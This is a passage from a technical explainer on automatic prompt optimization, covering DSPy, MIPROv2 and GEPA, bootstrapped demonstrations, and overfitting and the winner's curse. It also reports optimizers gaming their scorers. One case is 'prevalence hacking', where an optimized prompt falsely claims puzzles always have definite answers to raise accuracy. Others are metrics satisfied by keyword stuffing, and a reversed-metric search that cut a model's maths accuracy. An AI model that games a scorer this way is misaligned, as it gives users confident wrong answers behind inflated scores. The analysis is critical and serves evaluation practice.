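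| Comparison | Science | Arithmetic | Web of Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps against one call | No clear difference | No clear difference | Three steps better (p = 0.0037) |
| Wrong answers against correct ones | No clear loss | No clear loss | No clear loss |
| No answers against correct ones | No clear loss | No clear loss | Worse (p = 0.0022 with one call, below 0.0001 with three steps) |
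| Improving the prompt without examples, against no optimization | Better | Better | No clear gain |

Wrong answers caused no significant loss in the validated runs either, but with only five runs per condition, those tests could easily have missed one. The naive tests each had about a 79% chance of detecting a large loss and would often have missed a small one. The researchers also trained for 100 steps on consistently wrong answers, and the resulting prompts still didn't lead the model to give those answers. With correct answers, training accuracy was no higher after 100 steps than after the first ten.

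Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly improves general habits, such as reasoning before answering, not concluding "unknown" too soon and staying within the length limit. It can learn these without correct answers. In their view, examples still have some use, because three-step optimization clearly beat the version without examples on arithmetic and, with naive selection, on Web of Lies.

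It is unclear how far this result applies to the refund team. The answer to one science question rarely helps with the next, so these tasks may have offered little to learn besides good habits. The team's labels contain local rules that no model could have learned in training, so wrong labels might do more damage. Still, the result shows that a higher score after optimizing on 200 labelled emails doesn't prove that the prompt now contains the rules behind those labels.

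### Why testing several candidates helped

Validated selection gave no consistent advantage in the main experiment, but it helped on Web of Lies in a different setup, where an LLM critic graded each answer without seeing the correct one. The optimizer used the correct answers only to improve the critic's own prompt. Melcer and colleagues suggested that validation might block edits that make the prompt worse, or that it might provide more chances to find an unusually good prompt.

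To separate the two, they ran 40 new naive trials and 15 validated trials for each number of candidates from one to five. Choosing among five candidates beat naive selection (p = 0.0014), but testing a single candidate before accepting it did not (p = 0.44), though it would have blocked most bad edits. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of candidates, but the correlation was weak (Kendall's τ = 0.246, p = 0.0025). The benefit here seems to come mainly from drawing several prompts and keeping the best, much as in APE. This may not hold elsewhere. The researchers point out that 100 steps should also give 100 chances of a good prompt, yet their long runs levelled off early.

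### How much search is worth paying for

Several studies from 2026 remove parts of complex optimizers to see whether the results get worse. Chen, whose generate-and-select loop was the basic procedure described earlier, put that loop inside StablePrompt, an optimizer that trains its writing model by reinforcement learning, then froze the writing model and kept the rest. On standard classification tasks, the frozen model did about as well as the trained one, scoring 77.1% against 76.7%. The trained model scored 2.3 points higher on open-ended tasks and 1.8 points higher on a broad exam of academic knowledge. The test used Gemma 1.1 7B, a small, old model.

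Chen also compared the loop with GEPA, a newer optimizer that combines written reflection with an evolving population. With GPT-4.1-mini, the two had the same average accuracy over six benchmarks, but the loop used an average of 1,761 rollouts per benchmark and GEPA used 3,936. This was a single run, and the results differed by task. GEPA was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents, while the loop did better on tasks that require following precise instructions.

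*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) keeps the written feedback but drops the population of candidate prompts. A "teacher" model reads feedback from the rollouts, revises the one current prompt and repeats. This matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. Chang and Chen infer that a teacher's reasoning can partly replace elaborate search. In interactive games the two methods performed about equally, and GRPO, which trains the task model by reinforcement learning, did better on some tasks. The optimized prompts also helped other models, especially those from the same family. Chang and Chen describe these results as preliminary.

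Chen's loop roughly matched GEPA without written feedback, and Chang and Chen's method did so without a population, each on its own set of tasks, so neither part seems indispensable on average. Feedback appears to matter most when the starting prompt is poor. *ESPO* (2026) started several optimizers from the same deliberately weak prompt on seven datasets. COPRO and MIPROv2, which don't reflect on failures, averaged 50.9% and 44.0%. GEPA and the paper's own method, ESPO, which do, averaged 70.9% and 74.7%.

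There is no established ranking of search strategies. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared random search guided by errors, a genetic algorithm and a team of model agents that run diagnostic code, and none was best on all three benchmarks. Some researchers now leave the strategy to the model. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the whole search without an outside controller and beat GEPA on every task with the same number of task-model calls. It returned to earlier prompts when a line of revision failed, and it chose the final prompt from the full history instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

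Better models probably also explain why long searches have become less useful. In 2023, OPRO was still finding improvements after 100 steps, whereas Melcer and colleagues saw accuracy level off quickly. They suggest that a modern model writes a fairly complex prompt on its first attempt, so later rounds have less to add.

### Learning the task or learning the scorer

A capable prompt-writing model can learn more from each failure, but a failure reflects both the task and how the scorer judges it. One of the best prompts that Melcer and colleagues found for Web of Lies mixes the two. They tested its eight sections separately and found that the third had a marked effect on accuracy. That section told the model to be persistent and never to accept "unknown" prematurely, and claimed that "These puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

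The claim is false, because in some of the puzzles nobody can work out whether a particular person is lying, and "unknown" is the correct answer. But such cases are uncommon, and the model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown", so an instruction that nearly banned the word raised its accuracy. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking, because the instruction exploits how often each answer occurs.

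They traced the section to a batch in which the model had answered "unknown" throughout. For one puzzle, the LLM critic said that all three people in question were telling the truth, although the status of one could not be determined. The feedback on the outputs then included a fair criticism, that the model had given up too easily, and a claim that the puzzles had definitive answers. The editor added both to the prompt. When the feedback included the correct answers, it had to allow for "unknown", and the optimizer typically wrote milder and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches first. The task model often followed this advice only in part, gave up early and scored lower.

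Unlike the advice to persist, which helps with solving puzzles in general, the near-ban on answering "unknown" is specific to this collection. Both instructions raise the score on new puzzles from the same source, so a held-out test set wouldn't show which one is general. Under the near-ban, a user who needs to know when the evidence is insufficient would get confident wrong answers instead.

The critique in the refund example also mixes advice about the task with advice about satisfying the script. The difference between faulty and unwanted goods is part of the task. Putting the clause number first mainly satisfies the script, and the word limit does some of both, since customers do prefer shorter replies. The team could give the critic comments from staff instead of the script's reasons for each zero, which would make the critique more about what makes a good reply. But the script's scores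 would still determine which of the resulting prompts were kept.

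## What does it mean to compile a prompt program against a metric?

Many products divide a job among several model calls, each with its own prompt, as in the refund team's two-prompt version. The team can check the final reply but may have no examples of good intermediate steps. In that case, an optimizer has to improve both prompts using only a score for the final reply.

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for programs of this kind. It compares writing prompts by hand to setting a classifier's weights by hand. In DSPy, a developer writes a short program that states what each call takes in and returns, and an optimizer writes the prompts, a step the paper calls compiling.

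### A program for refund emails

A signature declares the inputs and outputs of one model call, as in `question -> answer`. It can include an instruction, but DSPy can build a basic prompt from the input and output names alone, so `english_document -> french_translation` produces a prompt to translate English to French. A module applies a prompting technique to a signature. `Predict` prompts the model for the output directly, while `ChainOfThought` prompts it to reason step by step first. Ordinary Python code connects the modules.

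```python
class RefundReply(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.choose = dspy.ChainOfThought("email, policy -> clause")
        self.write = dspy.Predict("email, policy, clause -> reply")

    def forward(self, email, policy):
        clause = self.choose(email=email, policy=policy).clause
        return self.write(email=email, policy=policy, clause=clause)

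def refund_metric(example, pred, trace=None):
    cites = example.clause in pred.reply
    short = len(pred.reply.split()) < 120
    return cites and short

optimizer = dspy.BootstrapFewShot(metric=refund_metric)
compiled = optimizer.compile(RefundReply(), trainset=emails)
```

Writing the metric as code makes it exact, including in ways that the team did not intend. A reply that mentions a refund of £14.20 counts as citing clause 4.2 because it contains the characters "4.2". A reply under 120 words that lists every policy clause passes on every email.

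The last two lines pass the program, the training emails and the metric to an optimizer, which returns a new copy of the program. *Optimizers*, a guide in DSPy's current documentation, covers about a dozen optimizers. Some write instructions, some choose demonstrations (worked examples that go into the prompt), some do both, and a few train the model's weights.

A compiler for an ordinary programming language can rewrite code freely as long as the result still does what the source code specifies. DSPy doesn't guarantee that a compiled program will still do what its source specifies. The program keeps the same input and output fields, but only the metric and the examples keep the new prompts directed at the intended task.

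### Bootstrapping demonstrations

A demonstration for the `choose` module needs an email, some reasoning and a clause. The team has emails and clauses but nobody has written out the reasoning. Bootstrapping fills the gap by running the program and saving its own successful work. According to DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, the basic optimizer works like this:

1. It copies the program to act as a "teacher" and gives the copy up to 16 labelled examples as demonstrations. The user can supply a stronger teacher instead.
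2. It takes a training example and removes it from the teacher's demonstrations, so that the teacher can't copy the answer.
3. It runs the teacher on the example and records the trace, which contains the inputs and outputs of every model call.
4. It applies the metric to the final output and discards the trace if the output fails.
5. If the output passes, it saves each call in the trace as a demonstration for the module that made the call.
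6. It keeps up to four of these demonstrations per module by default and fills the remaining slots, up to 16 in total, with labelled examples.

Step 5 saves every call in the trace, although the metric has scored only the last output. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that the whole trace is correct if the final output scores highly enough.

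In the refund program, this can go wrong when a customer's headphones arrive broken. Suppose `choose` wrongly returns clause 4.2, for unwanted goods. The `write` module also receives the email and the policy, and it cites the correct clause, 5.1, for faulty goods. The reply passes, so DSPy saves "broken headphones, clause 4.2" as a demonstration of how to choose a clause. The program could also choose the right clause for a bad reason, such as the age of the order, and the demonstration would then teach that reason.

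Such cases don't have to be common to end up in the prompt. Suppose `choose` picks the wrong clause for 10% of emails, `write` still produces a passing reply for half of those, and every email with the right clause gets a passing reply. About 5% of the passing traces then contain a wrong clause, and a set of four demonstrations has about a 19% chance of including at least one.

One of the prompts that Khattab and colleagues print seems to contain a weak step of this kind. The program searches Wikipedia twice to answer a question, which in the demonstration is when the first Twilight novel came out. The first search finds the Twilight series and another series of vampire romances, but the second query is for "the first of the vampire-themed fantasy romance novels" and doesn't name Twilight. Presumably the final answer passed anyway, because the first search had found enough or because the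 model knew the date.

### What bootstrapping gains

Imperfect demonstrations can still raise the score a lot. Khattab and colleagues tested a step-by-step program on the GSM8K maths problems. With GPT-3.5, it got 72.9% of the test problems right using demonstrations that the model had generated, and 72.4% using reasoning that people had written. With the smaller Llama 2 13B, it got 43.3% of the development problems right using the model's own demonstrations, and 34.3% using the human ones. The generated reasoning was therefore useful, but these scores don't measure how much of it was sound, because the metric extracted only the final number.

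A simpler program in the same experiment had no reasoning field, only `question -> answer`. GPT-3.5 got 25.2% of the test problems right without compiling and 61.7% after two rounds of bootstrapping. Khattab and colleagues inspected the compiled prompts and found that the model was reasoning inside the answer field. In one demonstration from the Llama 2 version, the answer field works out the price of three pairs of shorts and five shirts, subtracts a discount and ends with the total. The metric allowed this because it checked for a number at the end of the text.

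Reasoning before answering improves performance on a maths test, but the compiled program no longer returns what its signature suggests. Another part of a product that used the `answer` field as a number would receive a paragraph instead.

### Checking the steps in between

A DSPy metric can examine more than the final output. As DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation* explains, an optimizer can pass the metric a `trace` argument that lists each call with its inputs and outputs. The refund team could replace the last line of its metric with these:

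```python
    passed = cites and short
    if trace is not None:              # while optimizing
        chosen = trace[0][2].clause    # output of the first call
        return passed and chosen == example.clause
    return passed
```

This would reject the trace in which `choose` picked the wrong clause for the broken headphones. It works because the team has labelled each email with a clause. Nobody has labelled the reasoning, so a correct clause chosen for a bad reason would still pass.

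Stricter checks also leave fewer demonstrations to choose from. The optimizer can run the teacher several times on each example to find more passing traces, but every extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. DSPy's documentation warns that if the metric is unreliable, as an LLM judge may be, the selected demonstrations partly reflect its noise.

A variant of the optimizer builds many sets of demonstrations and returns the program with the best validation score. This should remove demonstrations that make the final replies worse. It won't reliably remove a wrong clause that `write` corrects, because such a clause hardly affects the final score.

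### MIPROv2: searching over combinations

Choosing demonstrations and instructions together creates a large search problem. If each of m modules has N candidate instructions and N candidate sets of demonstrations, the number of possible programs is

$$N^{2m}$$

With two modules and ten candidates of each kind, that makes 10,000 programs. Testing each on 200 emails would take two million rollouts. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues designed MIPRO, the basis of DSPy's current MIPROv2, to search such a space with far fewer:

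1. MIPRO bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each module.
2. A language model writes several instructions for each module. Its prompt can include a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code and some of the bootstrapped demonstrations.
3. MIPRO picks one instruction and one set of demonstrations for every module, runs the resulting program on a small random batch of examples and records the average score.
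4. A statistical model, called a surrogate, uses the scores so far to predict which combinations are promising, and MIPRO tries one of those next.
5. At regular intervals, MIPRO tests the combination with the best average on the whole training set. When the search ends, it returns the best of the fully tested programs.

The surrogate is a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. It divides past trials into better and worse ones, estimates how often each choice occurs in each group, and favours choices more typical of the better group. This is a form of Bayesian optimization, which accounts for the uncertainty of noisy scores. It also addresses the problem of deciding which prompt was responsible for a good result in a program with several modules.

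With Llama 3 8B as the task model, MIPRO beat the other optimizers in its study on five of seven programs, by as much as 13% in accuracy. Demonstrations usually contributed most, but instructions mattered more when a task had conditional rules. A refund policy consists mostly of such rules, so the team would probably need good instructions as well as good demonstrations.

The surrogate can only choose among the instructions from step 2. If none of them explains that faulty goods fall under clause 5.1, no number of trials will add the explanation. A faulty demonstration can also do damage both in the prompt itself and in the material the language model uses to write its instructions.

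### GEPA: learning from written feedback

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, writes new instructions throughout the search. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that a trace contains much more information than a score, and that a language model can use it to work out what went wrong. Their method starts by splitting the training examples into a feedback set and a validation set and scoring the starting program on the validation set. It then repeats these steps:

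1. GEPA samples one of the better candidates found so far. A candidate is a full set of prompts for the program.
2. It picks one module to revise, taking the modules in turn.
3. It runs the candidate on a few feedback examples and collects the traces, the scores and written feedback from the metric.
4. A "reflection" model reads this material, works out what caused the successes and failures, and rewrites the prompt of the chosen module.
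5. GEPA runs the revised program on the same few examples and discards it unless the score improves.
6. If the score improves, GEPA scores the revised program on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool of candidates.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, optimizing a program with two modules and 100 examples typically takes about 1,330 applications of the metric on the "light" setting and about 2,045 on the "heavy" one.

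The written feedback could be a compiler error message, a list of failed checks or a note from the person who labelled the example. For the broken headphones, the refund metric might return a score of 0 and the sentence "The item arrived broken, so clause 5.1 applies." If the metric returns only a number, the reflection model gets a generic line with the score.

To choose candidates in step 1, GEPA compares their scores on individual examples. It keeps every candidate that has the best score on at least one validation example, then removes those that another candidate equals on every example and beats on at least one. The rest form the Pareto set. Here are three invented candidates and their scores on four emails:

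| Candidate | Broken headphones | Unwanted shoes | Late return | Gift-card order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA drops R because P does at least as well on every email. It then samples P three times as often as Q, since P is best on three emails and Q on one. A search that always revised the candidate with the highest average would never return to Q, although only Q handles gift cards. GEPA would also keep Q if it had passed the gift-card email by listing every clause in the policy, because its scores would be the same.

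Agrawal and colleagues tested this selection rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. GEPA improved on the starting prompts by an average of 12.4 points. When they changed only the selection rule, the gain fell to 6.1 points with always revising the best candidate and 5.1 with keeping a beam of four.

### What the headline results amount to

The GEPA paper became well known for its comparison with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. Its abstract reports that GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average over six tasks and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts, and beat MIPROv2 by over 10%. The percentages are differences in points. These are the test scores for each task:

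| Task | Qwen3 8B: start | Qwen3 8B: GRPO | Qwen3 8B: MIPROv2 | Qwen3 8B: GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini: start | GPT-4.1 mini: MIPROv2 | GPT-4.1 mini: GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (delegating requests without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
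| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math (mixed maths) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA's average lead over GRPO is about 6 points, but almost all of it comes from two tasks, HotpotQA (19.0 points) and HoVer (13.7 points). On the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead was under one point, and GRPO led on AIME by 6 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so that gap is less than two problems. HotpotQA and HoVer both require the program to retrieve documents in several steps, and a written explanation of what to search for next may help more there than on other tasks. GRPO trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, though Agrawal and colleagues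 report a similar result with full training.

The figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench. GEPA found its best prompt there after 678 rollouts, while GRPO used 24,000. But GRPO ended slightly below the starting score, and GEPA gained only 1.7 points. A user can't know in advance when the best prompt will appear, so it is fairer to compare full rollout budgets. On average, GEPA's was about a sixth of GRPO's.

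GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every task with both models. Its average lead was about 7 points, and the "over 10%" describes only the tasks with the largest gaps. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter because they contained no demonstrations. Prompts that GEPA optimized for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 gained by optimizing for GPT-4.1 mini directly. The prompts must therefore contain more than tricks that work on only one model.

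Optimization sometimes lowered the test score. MIPROv2 took Qwen3 8B from 27.3 to 20.0 on AIME. A version of GEPA that merges modules from different candidates helped GPT-4.1 mini slightly on average, but lowered Qwen3 8B's IFBench score from 36.9 to 28.2. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the mixed results of merging to how they divided the budget and when they merged. Overfitting may also explain some of these losses.

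Later comparisons support GEPA's advantage over MIPROv2 more clearly than they support its design. GEPA had a wide lead in the ESPO experiments. But Chen's loop and Chang and Chen's method did about as well as GEPA without a Pareto set, which is hard to reconcile with the large benefit of Pareto selection in the original paper. The original test used a weaker model, which may have needed more varied candidates. A single run of a noisy search can also make a method look better or worse than it is.

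### What the user still has to write

The user has to supply the program, the examples and the metric, whichever optimizer they pick. DSPy's *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization* describes three common kinds of metric: comparison with a labelled answer, rules in code, and LLM judges. Its example is a program that writes a haiku for a given location, season and mood. The first metric gives a poem 0 if it contains the name of the season and 1 otherwise. GPT-5.4-nano scored 30%. Any text that leaves out the name of the season would get full marks, even if it wasn't a poem.

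The tutorial's metric is deliberately simple. Its sequel, DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, uses a longer one that checks the number of lines and syllables, the tense, the balance of parts of speech, and whether the poem avoids the first person, repeated input words and too many adjectives or articles. GEPA raised GPT-5.4-nano's score from 78.1% to 90.1%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 82.4% without optimization, and the sequel concludes that the small model had become better than the large one.

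That conclusion holds for the metric, but the tutorial includes no readers' opinions of the poems. The comparison also favours the optimized model, because GEPA's prompt includes many of the metric's rules. It tells the model to use few adjectives and articles and to avoid first-person pronouns, while the program's original instruction only asked, in one sentence, for a classical haiku. GEPA's prompt also asks for one small, observable moment tied to the location. That may well make a better haiku, but none of the listed checks test for such a moment.

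DSPy's *Where to go next* advises users to confirm that a metric captures what they care about before optimizing against it. It also recommends combining several kinds of check and guarding against keyword-stuffing, such as a refund reply that lists every clause. The guide to DSPy's optimizers adds that demonstrations tend to overfit more than instructions, so a team with few or unrepresentative examples should start with instructions.

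### What the framework cannot check

DSPy accepts any function as a metric and cannot check whether it measures the right thing. Some of its defaults can also hide a mistake. If a metric crashes on an example, DSPy's evaluation tool scores that example 0 and continues, so an email that crashes the metric because it has no clause label would look like an email with a bad reply.

The built-in judge SemanticF1 compares a response with a reference answer. During optimization it turns its score into a pass or a fail, with a pass mark of 0.66. A response that covers half of the reference answer and adds nothing wrong has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives

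$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

A refund reply that explains the rule but leaves out how to return the goods could pass the metric, and an optimizer that bootstraps demonstrations may then use it as an example of good work.

Two of GEPA's defaults matter even more for the refund team. If the user supplies no validation set, DSPy uses the training set, so GEPA chooses its winner on the same emails it used to write the edits. To concentrate on failures, GEPA also leaves examples with a perfect score out of what it gives the reflection model. "Clause 4.2 applies to your order" gets a perfect score under the team's metric, so the reflection model, which might well have flagged it as a poor reply, would never receive it.

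Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA with the same search procedure but the metric reversed, to find prompts that make a model fail. Each prompt still had to describe the task correctly and include everything needed to solve it. The prompt GEPA found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the original instructions. On AIME-2025, it cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most of the responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number, so the model may have solved many of the problems but lost the marks for leaving out the answer.

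## Do the gains hold on new inputs?

An optimizer normally reports how its winning prompt scored on the same examples it used to choose that prompt. That score is usually too high. A prompt wins partly because it is good and partly because it happens to suit those examples, and only the first advantage carries over to new inputs. The score can be too high even when the metric measures exactly what the user wants.

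### How luck can look like progress

Suppose an optimizer writes 50 prompts for the refund emails and all of them are equally good, so that 70% of replies to future emails would pass under any of them. The optimizer tests each prompt on its own random batch of 50 emails. Some batches are easier than others, so the measured pass rates spread around 70% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

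The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt will therefore score about

$$0.70 + 2.25 \times 0.065 \approx 0.85$$

The team would believe the search had gained 15 points, but the winning prompt would do no better than the other 49 on new emails. With 500 emails per prompt, the standard deviation falls to 0.020 and the best score to about 0.75. The number of prompts matters less than the number of emails. If 1,000 equally good prompts were tested on 50 emails each, the best score would be only about 0.91.

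Most optimizers test all their candidates on the same examples, which makes the effect smaller. An easy set of emails raises every prompt's score by a similar amount, so only luck that differs between prompts can put one ahead. Prompts that differ by a sentence or two fail on many of the same emails, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation between any two prompts' scores is ρ, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the excess would be half as large, and the best of the 50 would score about 77%.

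Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The top-scoring prompt is still the best guess when the prompts really differ, but the team needs examples that weren't used to choose it to find out how good it is. People who write prompts by hand have the same problem. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses the term "manual overfitting" for revising a prompt against a few visible inputs with no held-out examples. An optimizer makes many more comparisons, so it is more likely to pick a prompt that scored well by chance.

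### Why plausible text might resist overfitting

Prompt optimization probably overfits less than other kinds of machine learning. A neural network can have billions of adjustable weights, enough to memorize its training data. But a language model that writes prompts mostly produces text that makes sense for the task. Sensible instructions for answering refund emails are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of words, so the model has few chances to find a prompt that fits 200 emails by accident.

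In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made this argument for vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a written prompt for each category. They observed that prompts written by hand to do well on a training set also did well on held-out data. In their conference slides, *Understanding prompt engineering does not require rethinking generalization*, they claimed more firmly that searching over words in this setting "will not overfit".

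A standard inequality, often called an Occam bound, makes the argument precise. Let P(p) be the probability that a language model assigns to prompt p before anyone looks at the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of n examples, every prompt satisfies

$$\text{test error}(p) \le \text{training error}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(p)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where the test error is the average error over all inputs from the same source. The derivation takes three steps:

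1. For one prompt fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the test error exceeds the training error by more than ε. The limit is e^(−2nε²).
2. Each prompt gets a share, δP(p), of the total permitted probability of failure. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives the square root.
3. The probabilities P(p) add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. The inequality therefore holds for all prompts at once, including the one the optimizer picks.

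The term ln(1/P(p)) measures how improbable the prompt is, in units called nats. A prompt of 60 nats has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. For 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to

$$\sqrt{\frac{60 + 3.0}{1000}} \approx 0.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{300 + 3.0}{1000}} \approx 0.55$$

for prompts of 60 and 300 nats. If the training error is 10%, the bound guarantees a test error of at most 35% for the first prompt and 65% for the second. A guarantee of 65% is useless for a yes-or-no question, where guessing gets half the answers right. To bring the square root down to 0.10, the team would need about 3,150 examples for the first prompt and 15,150 for the second.

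### The bound favours short prompts

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, report that the bounds of Akinwande and colleagues were often within a few percentage points of the true test error when data were plentiful. With fewer than about 1,000 examples, the same approach gives guarantees too weak to use. They improve P by giving the language model a short description of the task before it assigns probabilities to prompts, so sensible prompts for that task become more probable.

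An experiment tested this on detecting hate speech in online comments, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, the ProTeGi search method and 150 to 300 examples. One run searched for the prompt with the highest training accuracy, and another for the prompt with the lowest bound. Both used the task description.

| What the search optimized | Prompt it found | Nats | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
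| Accuracy | A 30-word question about hatred, protected groups and intent | 83.3 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.953 |
| The bound | "Is this hate speech?" | 17.4 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 |

The bounds assume 160 examples for both prompts and come from a more elaborate inequality than the one above. The long question did better in training and worse on the test, as overfitting would predict, but the margins of error of the test results overlap, so this is only an illustration. The bound of 0.468 is far above the test error of 0.112. A bound limits the worst case, so a high bound doesn't guarantee low error, but it doesn't show that the prompt has overfitted either.

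The 30-word question came to about 2.8 nats per word. At that rate, 60 nats cover about 20 words and 300 nats about 110. Reflective optimizers such as GEPA can write prompts of more than 1,000 words. A 1,000-word prompt would come to about 2,800 nats, and with 500 examples the square root would be about 1.7, which is too large to rule out any error rate. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It proves that performance carries over to new inputs when the examples far outnumber the words or word pieces in the prompt, and shows that it may not once prompt length grows in proportion to the number of examples. The argument that plausible text is a small class therefore works well for a one-line instruction but poorly for a long manual.

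An experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* shows that an optimizer can put a lot of information about particular examples into a prompt. The task was to decide whether a statement is hearsay under US law. The task model's correct answers on 64 test questions rose from 44 to 47 when GPT-5 revised the prompt without access to those questions, and from 44 to 61 (95.3%) when GPT-5 received them as feedback. This was one run of an early version of the method, but a difference of 14 answers is unlikely to be due to luck.

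### Gains that shrank but survived

The main experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* held out the test examples. GPT-5 revised prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini in up to three rounds, on tasks in law, general knowledge, instruction following, maths and privacy. In the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 points on the test examples, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. The rest may have come from luck in selection and also from edits that fitted the validation examples, because GPT-5 received feedback on those examples from the second round on.

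An average score can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. On the hearsay task, one prompt raised GPT-4.1 Mini's validation score from 76% to 96%, but its test score only went from 35 correct answers out of 49 to 36. Seven answers changed from wrong to right and six from right to wrong. Running a model twice on the same prompt also changes some answers, but probably not 13. On the instruction-following task, rerunning an unchanged prompt on GPT-4o-mini changed one of 42 outcomes, while an edited prompt changed ten. An edited refund prompt could similarly keep its pass rate but start failing customers whom the old prompt had served well.

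*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A report with a wrong answer scores 0. Otherwise the score, between 0 and 1, depends on whether LLM judges find that the cited pages are relevant and support the claims. The researchers ran GEPA on the agent's two prompts with 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, then tested the result on a much larger test set of 500 tasks about topics that appeared in neither set.

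The validation score rose by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. The test score rose by 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107 for the gain. The improvement was real, but the validation gain was about 2.6 times as large as the test gain. Performance improved on 287 test tasks, got worse on 147 and stayed the same on 66. Two more runs with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the test tasks, against 0.290 and 0.147 on validation. The gap between validation and test gains varied between runs, so a team can't correct a validation gain by subtracting a standard amount.

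### Memorized answers that earned nothing

Nearly half of the winning prompt, by word count, was a list of training questions with their answers, but Lumer and colleagues found that memorization did not explain the inflated validation gain. On the 24 training questions, the gain was only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. The agent got about 92% of those answers right with either prompt, which may be why the list added so little. In the hearsay experiment, by contrast, the model initially got nearly a third of the answers wrong.

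The researchers also removed the memorized material and kept the general rules, such as supporting each claim with its own citation and checking that the cited page backs it up. On 100 test tasks, this shorter version scored 0.047 higher than the starting prompt, while the full version scored 0.083 higher. The difference between the two was small enough to be noise.

Lumer and colleagues attribute most of the gap between validation and test scores to the winner's curse, and a rough calculation supports them. Scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the average over 24 tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.06. GEPA produced seven candidates. If they were equally good and each was scored on different tasks, the best score would be about 0.08 too high. The winner's validation score was 0.093 above its test score. Since the candidates shared their validation tasks,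 luck in selection should account for less than 0.08, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. The starting prompt also happened to score 0.030 lower on validation than on the test, which made the validation gain look larger. The researchers didn't try a larger validation set, which would have been the most direct check.

The kind of feedback affected how much of the gain carried over to new tasks. When the feedback named the criterion a report had failed, GEPA's prompts gained an average of 0.075 on 120 new tasks. When the feedback was a single number, they gained 0.040 on validation but lost 0.021 on the new tasks. There were only two runs of each kind, but the result makes sense, because an optimizer without information about what went wrong has to depend more on trying prompts and keeping those that score well by chance.

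### A large loss that may not be overfitting

The most alarming result comes from *MAGE* (Singh, 2026), where optimization lowered scores on new problems. Singh used his own implementation of GEPA to optimize prompts for GPT-4o-mini on hard arithmetic problems, with 30 for training and 50 for testing. Over five runs, the optimized prompts averaged 34.0% on the test problems, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. Singh attributes the drop to the small training set, in which a few similar failures can dominate the feedback and push the prompt towards a narrow strategy.

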